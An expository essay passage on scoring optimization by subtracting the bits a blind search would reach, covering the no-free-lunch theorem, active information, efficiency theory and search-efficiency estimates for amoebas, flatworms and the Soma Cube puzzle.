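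A customer who needs the 39-bit answer only once, and pays the same price either way, has no reason to prefer the single machine to the thousand, but an investor deciding which project to expand does. Giving the blind searchers a thousand times as many machines would add ten bits, and the investor can predict this gain only by knowing how many evaluations they made to reach the first 39.

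## The view that blind search should be subtracted

The investor can tell the two projects apart by subtracting from each score the bits that a blind search would have reached with the same number of evaluations. For a result worth b bits that took Q evaluations, the calculation is

bits above baseline = b − log₂ Q

Both projects reached 39 bits in ten minutes. The thousand machines made 6 × 10¹¹ evaluations, which gives a baseline of 39.1 bits, so subtracting it leaves almost nothing. The single machine made 6 × 10⁸ evaluations, which gives a baseline of 29.2 bits, so subtracting it leaves 9.8 bits.

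The result also measures how much effort a method saves. A blind search needs 2ᵇ draws on average to match a b-bit result. If we call this number Q_blind, then b = log₂ Q_blind, and

b − log₂ Q = log₂(Q_blind/Q)

To match the single machine, a blind search would need about 900 times as many evaluations, and the base-2 logarithm of 900 is 9.8.

### How to read the score

A score of zero means that a blind search with the same budget would typically have done about as well, though the result may still be excellent. A blind search that runs for ten years instead of ten minutes reaches 48 bits instead of 29, but its score stays near zero. This partly answers Tyler's complaint that an algorithm has no definite score until someone specifies its resources, but the scores of other methods still depend on their resources. If a hill-climbing program gets stuck on a small hill in its first minute and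 keeps running, its score falls by one bit each time its total number of evaluations doubles.

A positive score of k bits means that each evaluation was as effective as about 2ᵏ blind ones. A blind search has at most a 1/2ᵏ chance of scoring k bits or more, which limits how far luck can explain the result. The locksmith who opens the five-wheel lock on the third try scores 16.6 − 1.6 = 15 bits, and a thief searching blindly would open it that quickly in only about one of every 33,000 searches. A thief who needs 100,000 tries scores zero, whereas optimization power alone gave both the thief and the locksmith 16.6 bits.

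A negative score means that a blind search would probably have done better. The cause may be bad luck, repeated tests of the same candidates, or false information. Dembski and Marks give the example of a thief who hears that every digit is odd when every digit is even. If he tries only odd digits, he never opens the five-digit lock. But if he drops the tip after testing all 3,125 odd combinations and then goes through the rest, he needs about 51,600 tries on average, compared with 50,000 for a blind search, a loss of only 0.04 bits.

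### Forty bits and eighty bits

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky used two minds to illustrate the weakness of dividing optimization by resources. One achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the other achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Division gives both the same score, but Yudkowsky suspected that the 80-bit mind was much better designed. Subtracting the bits that blind search would achieve gives the 80-bit mind a much higher score, if one operation counts as one evaluation.

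| | 40-bit mind | 80-bit mind |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Bits per trillion operations | 40 | 40 |
| Brute-force baseline (bits) | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Bits above baseline | 0.1 | 39.1 |

The 40-bit mind did no better than random guessing. A blind search would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ draws to match the 80-bit mind, or 600 billion times as many evaluations as that mind used.

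Dividing bits by effort is a mistake because it would make sense only if bits should grow in proportion to effort. A blind search that has run a trillion operations would need another 40 bits from the next trillion to keep its ratio constant, but it gains only one. Division also overrates very small systems, since a program that makes one random draw averages 1.44 bits per operation, while the 80-bit mind averages 40 trillionths of a bit.

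The scores depend on the assumption that one operation is one evaluation. If each evaluation takes a thousand operations, both baselines fall by ten bits and the minds score 10.1 and 49.1. The gap between them remains 39 bits as long as an evaluation takes both minds the same number of operations.

Yudkowsky's partial ordering cannot rank these two minds. Subtraction ranks them by using blind search to set a conversion rate between operations and bits, so someone who rejects that rate has no reason to accept the ranking.

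A commenter on the post objected that even after subtracting blind search, nobody knows how either mind would perform with the other's budget, and that a mind that can use extra resources well may deserve more credit than one that cannot.

### Where the extra bits come from

A searcher can beat the baseline if it can tell when part of a solution is correct. *The Architecture of Complexity*, by the economist Herbert Simon (1962), gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. On average, a blind search would test about fifty billion billion combinations to open it. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the correct setting, a thief can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 tests on average.

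The numbers are smaller for the five-wheel lock with the same defect. A thief turning one wheel through its ten settings hears the click after 5.5 tests on average, so the five wheels take 27.5 tests. Blind search without repeats takes about 50,000, or 1,818 times as many, so the thief saves 10.8 bits. The formula b − log₂ Q gives 11.8 bits because its baseline is a blind search that may repeat combinations, which takes twice as many tests.

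The clicks change what the thief learns from each test, but not the search space or the target. There are still 100,000 combinations, and one opens the lock. A wrong combination on a silent lock rules out only itself, whereas on a clicking lock, a click from the first wheel rules out 90,000 combinations, and silence from it rules out the 10,000 that share the setting he just tried on that wheel. Each extra wheel makes the blind search ten times as long but adds an average of 5.5 tests for the thief who listens. On Simon's safe, listening saves about 56 bits.

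A defective lock helps the thief only if he hears the clicks, knows what they mean and changes his search accordingly. If he takes them for the noise of a worn mechanism, he still needs about 50,000 tries.

Simon traced such selectivity to feedback during the search, as with the clicks, and to previous experience. A thief who already knows that all five digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to try, which saves five bits. A thief who remembers the whole combination opens the lock on the first try, so all 16.6 bits lie above the baseline.

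Simon concluded that human problem solving involves "nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". Subtraction measures the proportions. When the listening thief opens the lock in 27.5 tests, trial and error accounts for log₂ 27.5 = 4.8 of his 16.6 bits, and selectivity accounts for the remaining 11.8.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

None of this explains why zero should be set at blind search rather than at another simple method, such as hill climbing. The main argument for blind search comes from a theorem about search in general that Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

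The theorem concerns a finite set of candidates and a finite set of values. An objective function assigns one value to each candidate. A search method is any rule, deterministic or random, that picks the next untested candidate based on the results so far. Its performance after m tests can be any quantity that depends only on the m values found, such as the best of them. If we average performance over all possible objective functions, weighting each equally, every search method has the same average for any m.

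The theorem covers more than averages. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state it as an equality between counts. For any two methods A and B, any number of tests m and any performance level k,

number of functions on which A scores k = number of functions on which B scores k

To see why, suppose there are three boxes, A, B and C. Each is either empty (0) or holds a coin (1), so there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher always opens A and then B. Another opens B first, then A if B held a coin or C if B was empty.

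| Contents of A, B, C | What the fixed-order searcher sees | What the adaptive searcher sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible pairs of results appears twice in each column, so both searchers find at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements, though not the same six.

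No other rule can change these counts. Once a searcher has opened one box, four arrangements fit what they saw, and each unopened box holds a coin in exactly two of them. The next box they open therefore has a 50% chance of holding a coin, whichever one they choose.

The same reasoning proves the general theorem. With N candidates and V possible values, there are V^N functions. After m tests, V^(N−m) of them fit the results so far, and these are split equally among the V possible values of any untested candidate. Every sequence of m results therefore comes from exactly V^(N−m) functions, regardless of the rule used to choose the tests.

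### The conditions

A finite space is a mild requirement for computer searches because, as Wolpert and Macready point out, any digital computer represents numbers with a fixed number of bits. But *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) shows that such theorems hold for functions of a real number only in a few extreme cases.

Wolpert and Macready also count only tests of new candidates when they compare methods, although many practical methods return to candidates they have already tested. If these repeats counted, a method that makes them could do worse than blind search on average. The theorem also ignores computing time, so a method could compute for a year between tests without lowering its measured performance.

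The theorem doesn't always require weighting all functions equally, because a smaller set is sometimes enough. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version, which holds for a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that rearranging any function's values among the candidates always gives a function that is also in the set.

Suppose exactly one of four boxes holds a coin. Moving the coin to another box gives another of the four arrangements, so the set of arrangements is closed. Any searcher who never reopens a box finds the coin on the first try in one arrangement, on the second in another, and so on. The average is 2.5 tries. The average for blind search without repeats, (N + 1)/(K + 1), therefore applies to every method that avoids repeats, however clever, as long as every placement of the targets is equally likely.

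The silent five-wheel lock meets this condition, since every combination is equally likely to be right and all wrong ones look alike. No method of choosing combinations can average fewer than 50,000.5 tries.

The clicking lock does not meet this condition. If a combination's value is the number of correct wheels, then changing one digit changes the value by at most one. Randomly rearranging the values among the combinations would destroy this pattern. The thief would still hear clicks, but he could no longer use them to work out which wheel was right. Averaged over all rearrangements, his method would do no better than blind search.

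### What follows for the zero point

Averaged over all functions, hill climbing does no better than blind search, or even than deliberately walking downhill when the goal is to reach the top. Wolpert and Macready expected readers to find this surprising. It is less surprising given that, in nearly all functions, a candidate's neighbours are a poor guide to where the best values lie. For example, if ten candidates in a row each have a whole-number value from 1 to 10, fewer than two in 100,000 of the possible functions never change by more than one between neighbours.

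The theorem applies to optimization power as well as to raw values, because rearranging a function's values doesn't change the share of candidates at each value. A given value is therefore still worth the same number of bits. Under the theorem's conditions, no method averages more bits above baseline than blind search without repeats.

Two methods with equal averages are not necessarily interchangeable. Wolpert and Macready point out that one method might beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose to it narrowly on many more. Someone who cared mainly about avoiding disasters could prefer the first method without contradicting the theorem.

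If a method keeps beating blind search, it must suit the problems it meets. Wolpert and Macready express this as a sum over functions:

average performance = Σ (probability of meeting function f) × (performance of the method on f)

The probability that the world supplies a given function doesn't depend on the method used, and it doesn't affect how well a method performs on that function. A method does well overall if it performs best on the functions that come up most often, which Wolpert and Macready call being "aligned" with them.

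Suppose the coin in the four-box example is never in the fourth box and is equally likely to be in each of the other three. A searcher who leaves the fourth box until last now needs two tries on average. One who opens it first needs three, and one who opens the boxes in random order still needs 2.5. The difference between two and three tries comes entirely from how well the search order fits where the coin is likely to be.

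Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Thousands of person-years of research have presumably produced algorithms that suit the versions of the problem that interest researchers. Dembski and Marks conclude that when a search does surprisingly well, either the problem was easier for random search than it looked, or someone built knowledge of the problem into the method.

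*Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer, 2022) summarizes the theorem as saying that no search works better on average than a blind one. Active information, one of the published measures that start from blind search, is based on this reasoning. Chis-Ciure and Levin's K uses a similar comparison.

The theorem alone does not single out blind search, however. If every method has the same average, hill climbing could also supply the zero. Search in random order is the better candidate because its expected result is the same for every arrangement of a given set of values, and a zero point should not depend on which problems an examiner chooses. Hill climbing does well on smooth arrangements and badly on deceptive ones, and it matches the blind level only when averaged over all of them.

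Wolpert and Macready give a further reason to use random search as a benchmark. For any fixed problem, the share of all possible search methods that reach a given level within a given number of tests equals the chance that a random search does so. If an agent finishes ten bits above baseline, at most about one in a thousand of all possible methods would have done as well on that problem with that many tests. Such a result is less impressive than it sounds, because most possible methods are arbitrary rules that nobody would use. Still, the baseline is the performance of a typical method when nobody has matched methods to the problem.

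They also suggest making the comparison at each improvement during a search. When a method beats its best result so far, an observer can count the tests it took and compare that number with the average a random search would have needed from the same point. If one candidate in a thousand would beat the current best, a random search needs about 1,000 more tests. A method that needs 40 has saved 960 tests, or 4.6 bits for that step. A plot of these differences shows where the method made good use of the problem and where it did no better than guessing.

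### Problems with structure

An obvious reply is that the problems people face are not drawn at random from all possible functions. Engineers work on problems in which similar designs usually perform similarly, and scientists work on problems governed by physical laws. Most possible functions have no such regularity and never come up in practice.

Igel and Toussaint's results support this reply. Even for four boxes that may each hold a coin, only 31 of the 65,535 possible non-empty sets of arrangements are closed under permutation, and the share shrinks extremely fast as the space grows. They also show that ordinary assumptions are enough to break this closure, such as that neighbouring candidates never differ by the largest possible amount, or that the function always has fewer separate low points than it could have. In such cases some methods can beat others on average, though Igel and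 Toussaint note that this falls short of a free lunch.

Wolpert agrees that the uniform average is unrealistic. He says it is a tool for proving results about other distributions, not a description of the world. The theorems therefore give no reason to doubt that some methods work better than others in practice.

The baseline still holds because calculating it doesn't involve averaging uniformly over functions. For a particular problem, the expected result of a random search depends only on how many candidates are good enough and how many tests the searcher makes. Both numbers stay the same whether the good candidates lie together on a smooth hill or are scattered through the space. Other methods may score far above zero on real problems, but blind search doesn't score any higher on them.

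Wolpert and Macready stress that the existence of structure in a problem is no reason to prefer one search method to another, since the searcher must know what the structure is and build it into the method. Hill climbing does well on a landscape with smooth slopes but worse than guessing on one with misleading slopes, which is also structured. Wolpert proves a version of the theorem that averages over all possible probability distributions of problems instead of over single problems, and every method still performs equally well on average. Knowing only that problems are not uniformly distributed therefore gives a searcher no reason to choose one method over another.

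The reader who set the two tasks of ten million bits made a related point in the discussion of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. If intelligence is efficient optimization across many domains, those presumably can't be all possible domains, because no mind would have an advantage across the full set. A score for general ability therefore needs a list of problems, or at least a weighting of them, as well as a zero point.

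The reply does show that zero lies well below ordinary competence. Legg's simple hill-climbing program would still earn a large positive score on most problems with helpful slopes, and subtraction can't determine whether the solver or the problem deserves the credit. Yudkowsky considered an alternative that would have partly accounted for this. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, one could divide by the optimization that had already gone into the system instead of by its resources. Subtracting log₂ Q removes only the effort of the present search, so the score still includes the years that programmers spent on a method or the ages that evolution spent on a brain.

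A high score also doesn't guarantee that the fit will last. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Smith's algorithms have beaten Jones's on most past problems, and Jones may have simply used random search every time. Without some assumption about how future problems relate to past ones, Smith's record gives no reason to expect another win. Scientists make such an assumption whenever they judge a method by its results on data held back for testing. Wolpert notes that this assumption is hard to express mathematically but that nobody disputes it. Using bits above baseline to predict how a mind will do on new problems requires the same assumption.

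## Published measures that start from blind search

Several published measures assign a score of zero to blind search. Each compares a searcher's results, or the effort it used, with those of a blind search on the same problem. The measures differ in how much effort the blind search can use and which moves it can make, and these choices can affect a score more than the searcher's skill does.

### Active information

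Dembski and Marks's measure compares chances of success. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and a search that uses some knowledge of the problem succeeds with probability q, they define three quantities:

endogenous information = −log₂ p

exogenous information = −log₂ q

active information = log₂(q/p)

Endogenous information is the difficulty of the problem for a blind searcher, exogenous information is the difficulty that remains for an informed searcher, and active information is the first minus the second.

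Dembski and Marks give a thief eight tries at the five-wheel lock. Searching blindly, he has an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it, so the endogenous information is 13.6 bits. A tip that every digit is even raises his chance to 8 in 3,125, so the exogenous information is 8.61 bits. The tip therefore saves five bits. The number of tries is the same in both cases, so it cancels out and doesn't affect the saving.

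A search that always succeeds scores the full endogenous information, and one misled by false information scores below zero. For example, knowing how often each letter occurs in English gives someone guessing a text an advantage of about 0.7 bits per character. But someone who used those frequencies to guess a passage from the novel *Gadsby*, which contains no letter E, would do far worse than a blind guesser.

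A larger example uses the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" from *Hamlet*. It has 28 characters, and each could be any of 26 letters or a space, so a single random guess has one chance in 27²⁸, and the endogenous information is 133 bits. In what Dembski and Marks call partitioned search, the searcher keeps every correct character in place and redraws the others, much like the thief with the clicking lock. After Q guesses, each character has a (26/27)^Q chance of still being wrong, so the chance of having the whole line is

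q = (1 − (26/27)^Q)²⁸

With 100 guesses, q is 52%. A blind searcher with 100 guesses at the whole line has about one chance in 10³⁸, so the active information is 126 bits. A systematic searcher can identify a line of any length in at most 26 guesses by guessing all As, then all Bs and so on.

### Work counted as information

The two searches make the same number of tries in both of these examples, but not elsewhere in the paper. Dembski and Marks credit Q blind queries with log₂ Q bits by comparing the chance of success in Q tries with the chance in one.

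The computer scientist Tom English objected to this in *Work is not information* (2009). Dembski and Marks cite his earlier theorem about search in support of their approach. English imagined looking for a DNA sequence of 300 bases by rolling a four-sided die 300 times and then testing the result in an experiment. Someone who repeats the procedure 1,000 times is more likely to find the sequence, but has only done more work and knows no more about where it lies than someone who does it once. Yet the formula gives the repeated search about ten bits, in a paper that describes active information as measuring "the problem-specific information that assists a search".

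English found the same fault in Dembski and Marks's treatment of evolutionary search, where a parent has several offspring and the fittest one survives. If each offspring has a 1% chance of improving on its parent, there is a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred will. The increase from 1% to 63% counts as six bits of active information, all of it from the number of offspring.

The objection is correct, but it applies to the reference and not to the formula. Dembski and Marks themselves write that "other baselines can be used". If the blind search also gets Q tries, the measure becomes

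log₂(chance of success in Q informed tries / chance of success in Q blind tries)

and a blind searcher scores zero however long they search. When success is unlikely in either case, this equals the original figure, measured against a single try, minus log₂ Q.

The correction changes some of the paper's results. Suppose a searcher divides the *Hamlet* line into four blocks of seven characters and learns after each guess which whole blocks are correct. For W blocks and Q guesses, Dembski and Marks give the active information as about W log₂ Q, which is 39.9 bits for four blocks and 1,000 guesses. Blind search with 1,000 guesses accounts for ten of those bits, so the feedback contributes (W − 1) log₂ Q, or 29.9 bits. With a single block there is no partial feedback, and the corrected formula properly gives zero.

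Dembski and Marks also propose an average, the endogenous information divided by the number of queries needed to extract it. Like every measure that divides bits by effort, this average can be lower on a problem where the search saves more compared with blind search. They apply it to a program that starts with a string of bits that are all wrong, flips one random bit at a time, and keeps the change if it helps. A 10-bit string takes 29 flips on average and a 131-bit string takes 715, so the program scores 0.34 bits per query on the short string and 0.18 on the long one. Yet it saves 122 bits compared with blind search on the long string and 5 on the short one.

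In January 2010 English added a correction to the DNA example, noting that the searcher was not wholly uninformed because they somehow knew the sequence was 300 bases long. Giving both searches equal effort does not remove this kind of knowledge, because it is built into the search space they share.

### The argument about evolution

Dembski and Marks belong to the intelligent design movement, which holds that some features of living things are best explained by a designer. Erik Tellgren, in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, describes Dembski as one of the movement's most influential contributors. The formula for active information does not depend on accepting intelligent design.

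Dembski and Marks's conclusions about evolution don't follow from the arithmetic alone. In the 2009 paper, they argue that simulations of evolution succeed because programmers put active information into them, and that it is inappropriate to say these programs create new information. They ask researchers to report how hard a problem is for blind search and how much problem-specific information the program contains. This request is reasonable, and such reports would be just as useful for judging any other search program.

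A later paper by Dembski, Winston Ewert and Marks treats every possible probability distribution over outcomes as a "search" and calculates a limit on how many of these searches can do well. Their average chance of hitting the target is p, the same as for one random draw. At most a fraction p/q of them can therefore succeed with probability q or more, since otherwise the average would be higher than p. For example, at most one in 1,000 searches can be at least 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a random draw. According to the population geneticist Joe Felsenstein and English, in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Dembski, Ewert and Marks's paper implies that a designer must have chosen such a search.

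Felsenstein and English reply with a simple model of natural selection. An organism has a sequence of 1,000 DNA bases. Each base could change to any of three others, so the sequence has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one base. In each generation the organism moves to the fittest neighbour if that neighbour is fitter than its current sequence. The target is the single fittest sequence. An organism that starts at a random sequence will reach the target within one move if it starts there or at any of the target's 3,000 neighbours, so it is about 3,001 times as likely to succeed as a random draw. Felsenstein and English conclude that organisms that differ in fitness will do far better than most of the "searches" in the later paper, even if nobody chooses the fitness values.

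This works as a reply to Dembski, Ewert and Marks, who also use a single draw as their reference. If the reference is instead a blind search that tests as many sequences as the model does, the first move scores zero. The model compares 3,001 sequences to make that move, and a blind search that tested 3,001 sequences would be just as likely to include the target.

The same is true on what Felsenstein and English call a white-noise surface, where changing one base is as disruptive as changing them all. In English's simulations of such surfaces, the organism typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences, which is 12.3 bits of optimization. But the organism has to examine at least 3,001 sequences before it can stop, and the best of 3,001 random draws beats 99.97% of sequences on average. Almost all of the 12.3 bits therefore come from the number of sequences examined, as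 expected from the no-free-lunch theorem.

By contrast, on a smooth surface with no local peaks to get stuck on, an organism that makes 49 moves can reach the target from any of about 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ starting points, which raises its chance of success by 356 bits. The roughly 147,000 sequences it examines on the way account for 17 of those bits, and the smoothness of the surface accounts for the other 339.

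Felsenstein and English's stronger argument is therefore that fitness surfaces are smooth because of ordinary physics, in which distant things interact weakly. Most changes to a gene do not alter the effect of every other change, so two harmful changes will usually be harmful together, and two helpful ones helpful. They write that whether a designer is responsible for the laws of physics is a question for cosmologists, not biologists. They also doubt that evolution is a search for a target, since a species can flourish without reaching its fittest possible form.

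The amount of active information is the same whether the fit between a process and its surface came from a programmer, physics or a designer.

### Active information as a statistical test

Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer have since used active information to test whether a process had any knowledge of its target. The ratio q/p is also a likelihood ratio: when a search succeeds, an observer should multiply the odds that the searcher was informed by q/p. A thief who knows that the digits are even is 32 times as likely to open the lock within eight tries as one who knows nothing. An observer who thought the thief equally likely to know or not know this, and then saw the lock open within eight tries, should give odds of 32 to one that the thief knew.

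If the process can run many times, an observer can estimate q from how often it succeeds. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer prove that the chance of mistaking a blind process for an informed one then falls exponentially with the number of runs. They also let the blind distribution depend on when an uninformed process stops, so the observer can compare an evolutionary process with an undirected one that has run for just as long.

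The test still requires someone to describe what blind chance would produce. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer apply the test to the claim that the constants of nature are finely tuned for life. A constant that could take any positive value has no uniform distribution, since equal weights over an infinite range cannot add up to one. So they choose the most spread-out distribution that satisfies certain constraints, and where the constraints leave room for choice, they use the version that makes a life-permitting value most probable. This gives a lower bound on the active information, but only for someone who accepts the constraints.

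### Efficiency theory

In *Efficiency Theory* (2011), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force. General intelligence is the same ability across a variety of problems. Yampolskiy proposes to score an algorithm with a ratio:

normalized efficiency = resources the algorithm uses / resources brute force uses

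The ratio divides the amount of a resource that an algorithm uses by the amount that brute force uses. The resource may be computational steps, memory cells, symbols or bits of communication. A ratio of one means the algorithm is no better than brute force, and smaller ratios are better. For steps, the negative base-2 logarithm of the ratio is the number of bits by which the algorithm beats brute force.

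Yampolskiy noticed that there are infinitely many brute-force algorithms, some much worse than others, so the baseline is the most efficient one, which considers every possible solution but no impossible ones. *Efficiency Theory* contains no worked example, but the travelling salesman problem shows why this condition matters. With 20 cities, there are about 6.1 × 10¹⁶ different round trips. A cruder program might test all 1.0 × 10²⁶ lists of 20 city names, including those that repeat one city and omit another. Using that program as the baseline would add 31 bits to the score of every other algorithm.

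The standard shortcut for this problem, dynamic programming, finds the best routes through small groups of cities and reuses them for larger groups. For n cities it takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps, or about 420 million for 20 cities. If each round trip counts as one step, this saves 27 bits over the best brute-force algorithm. But dynamic programming has to store about 21 million partial results, whereas brute force stores only the current route and the best one so far. Dynamic programming is therefore far worse than brute force by Yampolskiy's ratio for memory. *Efficiency Theory* discusses such trades between time and memory but does not give a way to combine the two ratios into one score.

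Impossible solutions are also hard to separate from wrong ones. If a thief has been told that every digit of a five-digit combination is even, combinations with odd digits are arguably impossible. He gets five bits of credit for using the tip if the baseline includes those combinations, and none if it leaves them out.

Yampolskiy's definition gives credit for designing an algorithm, while the ratio measures how well the algorithm runs. Yampolskiy points out that a program could design an algorithm by brute force, trying every possible algorithm up to a certain length until it found an efficient one. That algorithm would have an excellent ratio even though no intelligence went into its design. Yampolskiy suggests separately measuring the least intelligence someone needs to design or understand an algorithm, but concedes that nobody can currently compute this. The proposed stand-in, the number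 of scientific papers on the problem, is a very rough guide.

### Search efficiency in living things

Chis-Ciure and Levin, whose paper appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in November 2025, want a measure that applies equally to cells, tissues and animals with brains. Their search efficiency compares costs:

K = log₁₀(expected cost of a random walk / expected cost of the organism's search)

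K uses a base-10 logarithm, so each unit equals 3.32 bits. If cost means the number of evaluations and the random walk draws candidates independently, K is the same quantity as bits above baseline, on a different scale.

A random walk usually moves from its present state to a randomly chosen neighbouring one, rather than drawing each state independently, so it can return to earlier states. Chis-Ciure and Levin require the walk to have the same possible states as the organism, the same permitted moves and the same cost for each move. Otherwise, a walk at a disadvantage would make the organism look more intelligent than it is. They chose chance as the reference because it does not favour any lineage, whereas a comparison with human or animal behaviour would have assumed what intelligence looks like.

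Their first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which follows a chemical signal to food about 100 micrometres, or ten cell lengths, away. Without a signal, cells spread out at a rate D of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that a random walk over the distance L takes L²/D, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that the amoeba takes about 100 seconds when it follows the signal. This makes it 150 to 200 times as efficient as the random walk, so K is 2.18 to 2.30, or 7.2 to 7.6 bits.

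Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that L²/(2D) is an equally common formula and would lower the result by one bit. The amoeba's assumed speed matters more. Covering 100 micrometres in 100 seconds requires a speed of 60 micrometres per minute, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the amoeba as pushing out a three-micrometre extension about every 15 seconds. If it advances by one extension at a time, it moves at only 12 micrometres per minute and needs 500 seconds, which reduces its score to about five bits.

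A different error makes the score too low. L²/D is roughly how long a random walker takes to get 100 micrometres from its starting point in any direction, but the amoeba has to reach one particular place. If the food is a patch with a radius of 10 micrometres in the middle of a round dish two millimetres across, the standard diffusion equation gives an average of about 23 days for a random walker that starts 100 micrometres from the centre. Compared with 100 seconds, that gives a score of 14 bits. A larger dish would raise the score further, even if the amoeba did the same thing.

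The ratio of blind to informed search times can also depend on the searcher's budget. *Optimal Search Strategies under Finite Resource Constraints* (2026) compares blind and informed ways of using a limited resource during a random search. In a model where the resource is the work done by an external pull, the advantage of being informed is greatest at an intermediate budget. At large budgets, it halves, or falls by one bit, each time the budget doubles. In another of the paper's models, the advantage grows without limit as the budget increases. A single value of K therefore describes an organism with a particular budget, and may not hold for the same organism with a larger one.

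### Seventy bits for a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin's second example is the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow its head. In the experiments they use, biologists kept worms in a solution of barium chloride, which disrupts the electrical signals between cells. About 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had grown normal heads that tolerated barium. Worms that then spent 30 days in fresh water lost this tolerance, and a second exposure destroyed their heads within a day, so the tolerance was not a permanent genetic change.

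The new heads differed from ordinary ones in the activity of about 2,700 genes, or 2% of the sequences examined. To estimate how long a blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a change in exactly ten of these genes. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. They assume that the worm has 100,000 stem cells and that each tries one combination every 30 hours, so covering every combination would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm took 37 days, so K is about 21, or roughly 70 bits. The paper's headline claim that simple organisms can be up to a sextillion (10²¹) times as efficient as chance comes from this estimate.

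The number ten is a supposition, and it determines almost the whole result. Repeating the calculation with fewer genes gives much smaller scores.

| Genes that must change together | Combinations | Time for blind search | K | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 million | 46 days | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 112 years | 3.0 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 41 million years | 8.6 | 28.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 | 70.7 |

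If two genes were enough, the worm would have done hardly better than chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative because ten is so much smaller than 2,700, but many of the 2,700 genes may have changed as a result of the adaptation without being needed for it. Drugs that block one type of ion channel, TRPM, remove the tolerance, so that channel appears to be necessary, but this doesn't show how many other changes the worm had to find at the same time.

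The model also assumes that only one combination works. If a million worked, a blind search would be a million times as fast and K would fall from 21 to 15. Other simplifications lower K. For example, the model restricts the blind search to genes that changed in worms that had already adapted, which gives the search part of the answer. Choosing ten from all 138,026 sequences would raise K to about 38, or 127 bits.

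Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the random walk used for comparison. In their example of a small brain circuit of 10,000 neurons, the walk could vary the connection strengths, the firing rates or whole sequences of electrical spikes, and each choice would change K. They argue that using K at least requires researchers to state such assumptions and show how much they matter.

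Scoring an organism with K has an advantage over calling it intelligent without a number, but it does not make the amoeba's and flatworm's scores comparable, though Chis-Ciure and Levin hope to place amoebas, flatworms and the vertebrate brain on one scale. The flatworm's score is about 63 bits higher than the amoeba's, but the flatworm's comes from counting combinations of genes and the amoeba's from the time a cell takes to wander across a surface. K is better suited to comparing two organisms, or two strategies, on the same problem with the same random walk, because an error in the estimate for the walk then cancels out.

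K scores cannot always be added together. Chis-Ciure and Levin show that K is additive if the efficiency ratios of a search's stages multiply. This happens when a blind searcher would have to get every stage right at once, as with a combination lock that does not reveal when a single wheel is correct. But if an organism completes two separate tasks, each in 100 seconds instead of the 1,000 that a random walk would take, it spends 200 seconds instead of 2,000, so its overall K is still 1, not 2.

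### A puzzle with both searches run

The flatworm's random walk is hypothetical and would take too long to finish, but on a smaller problem researchers can run both the unguided search and the guided one. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow, 2025) does this with the Soma Cube, a puzzle in which seven pieces made of small cubes fit together into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. The puzzle has 240 solutions, not counting rotations and reflections.

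Their simplest program places pieces at random in the empty space. When no remaining piece fits, it takes back its last move and tries another. A second program works in the same way but fills the cells of the cube in a fixed order, starting from a corner. Kardeş and colleagues measure the cost of each search by its effective branching factor, b, the average number of new positions that each position leads to. It satisfies

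1 + b + b² + b³ + b⁴ + b⁵ + b⁶ = N

where N is the total number of positions the program generates. Kardeş and colleagues report a branching factor of 9.52 for the random program and 6.89 for the ordered one. The difference looks modest, but the formula turns these figures into about 832,000 positions and 125,000. Filling the cells in order makes the search 6.6 times as cheap, a saving of 2.7 bits.

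The random program never lets pieces overlap and gives up on an arrangement as soon as it gets stuck, so it is not strictly a blind search. A blind searcher would put each of the seven pieces in a random position inside the cube and only then check whether they fit. There are 6.3 × 10¹³ ways to do that, and 11,520 of them are solutions if rotations and reflections count separately, so a blind searcher would need about 5.5 billion attempts on average. If one attempt takes as much computation as generating one position, the random program is already 12.7 bits above the brute-force baseline. Most of the ordered program's 15.4 bits therefore come from placing pieces one at a time and backing out of dead ends, which a person handling solid pieces does without thinking.

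Kardeş and colleagues similarly argue that the puzzle's physical form rules out much of the search, because solid blocks cannot occupy the same space and gravity leads people to finish the bottom layer first. They rewrote the puzzle as a logical formula with more than 150,000 clauses, which has the same solutions but which no person could solve by direct reasoning.

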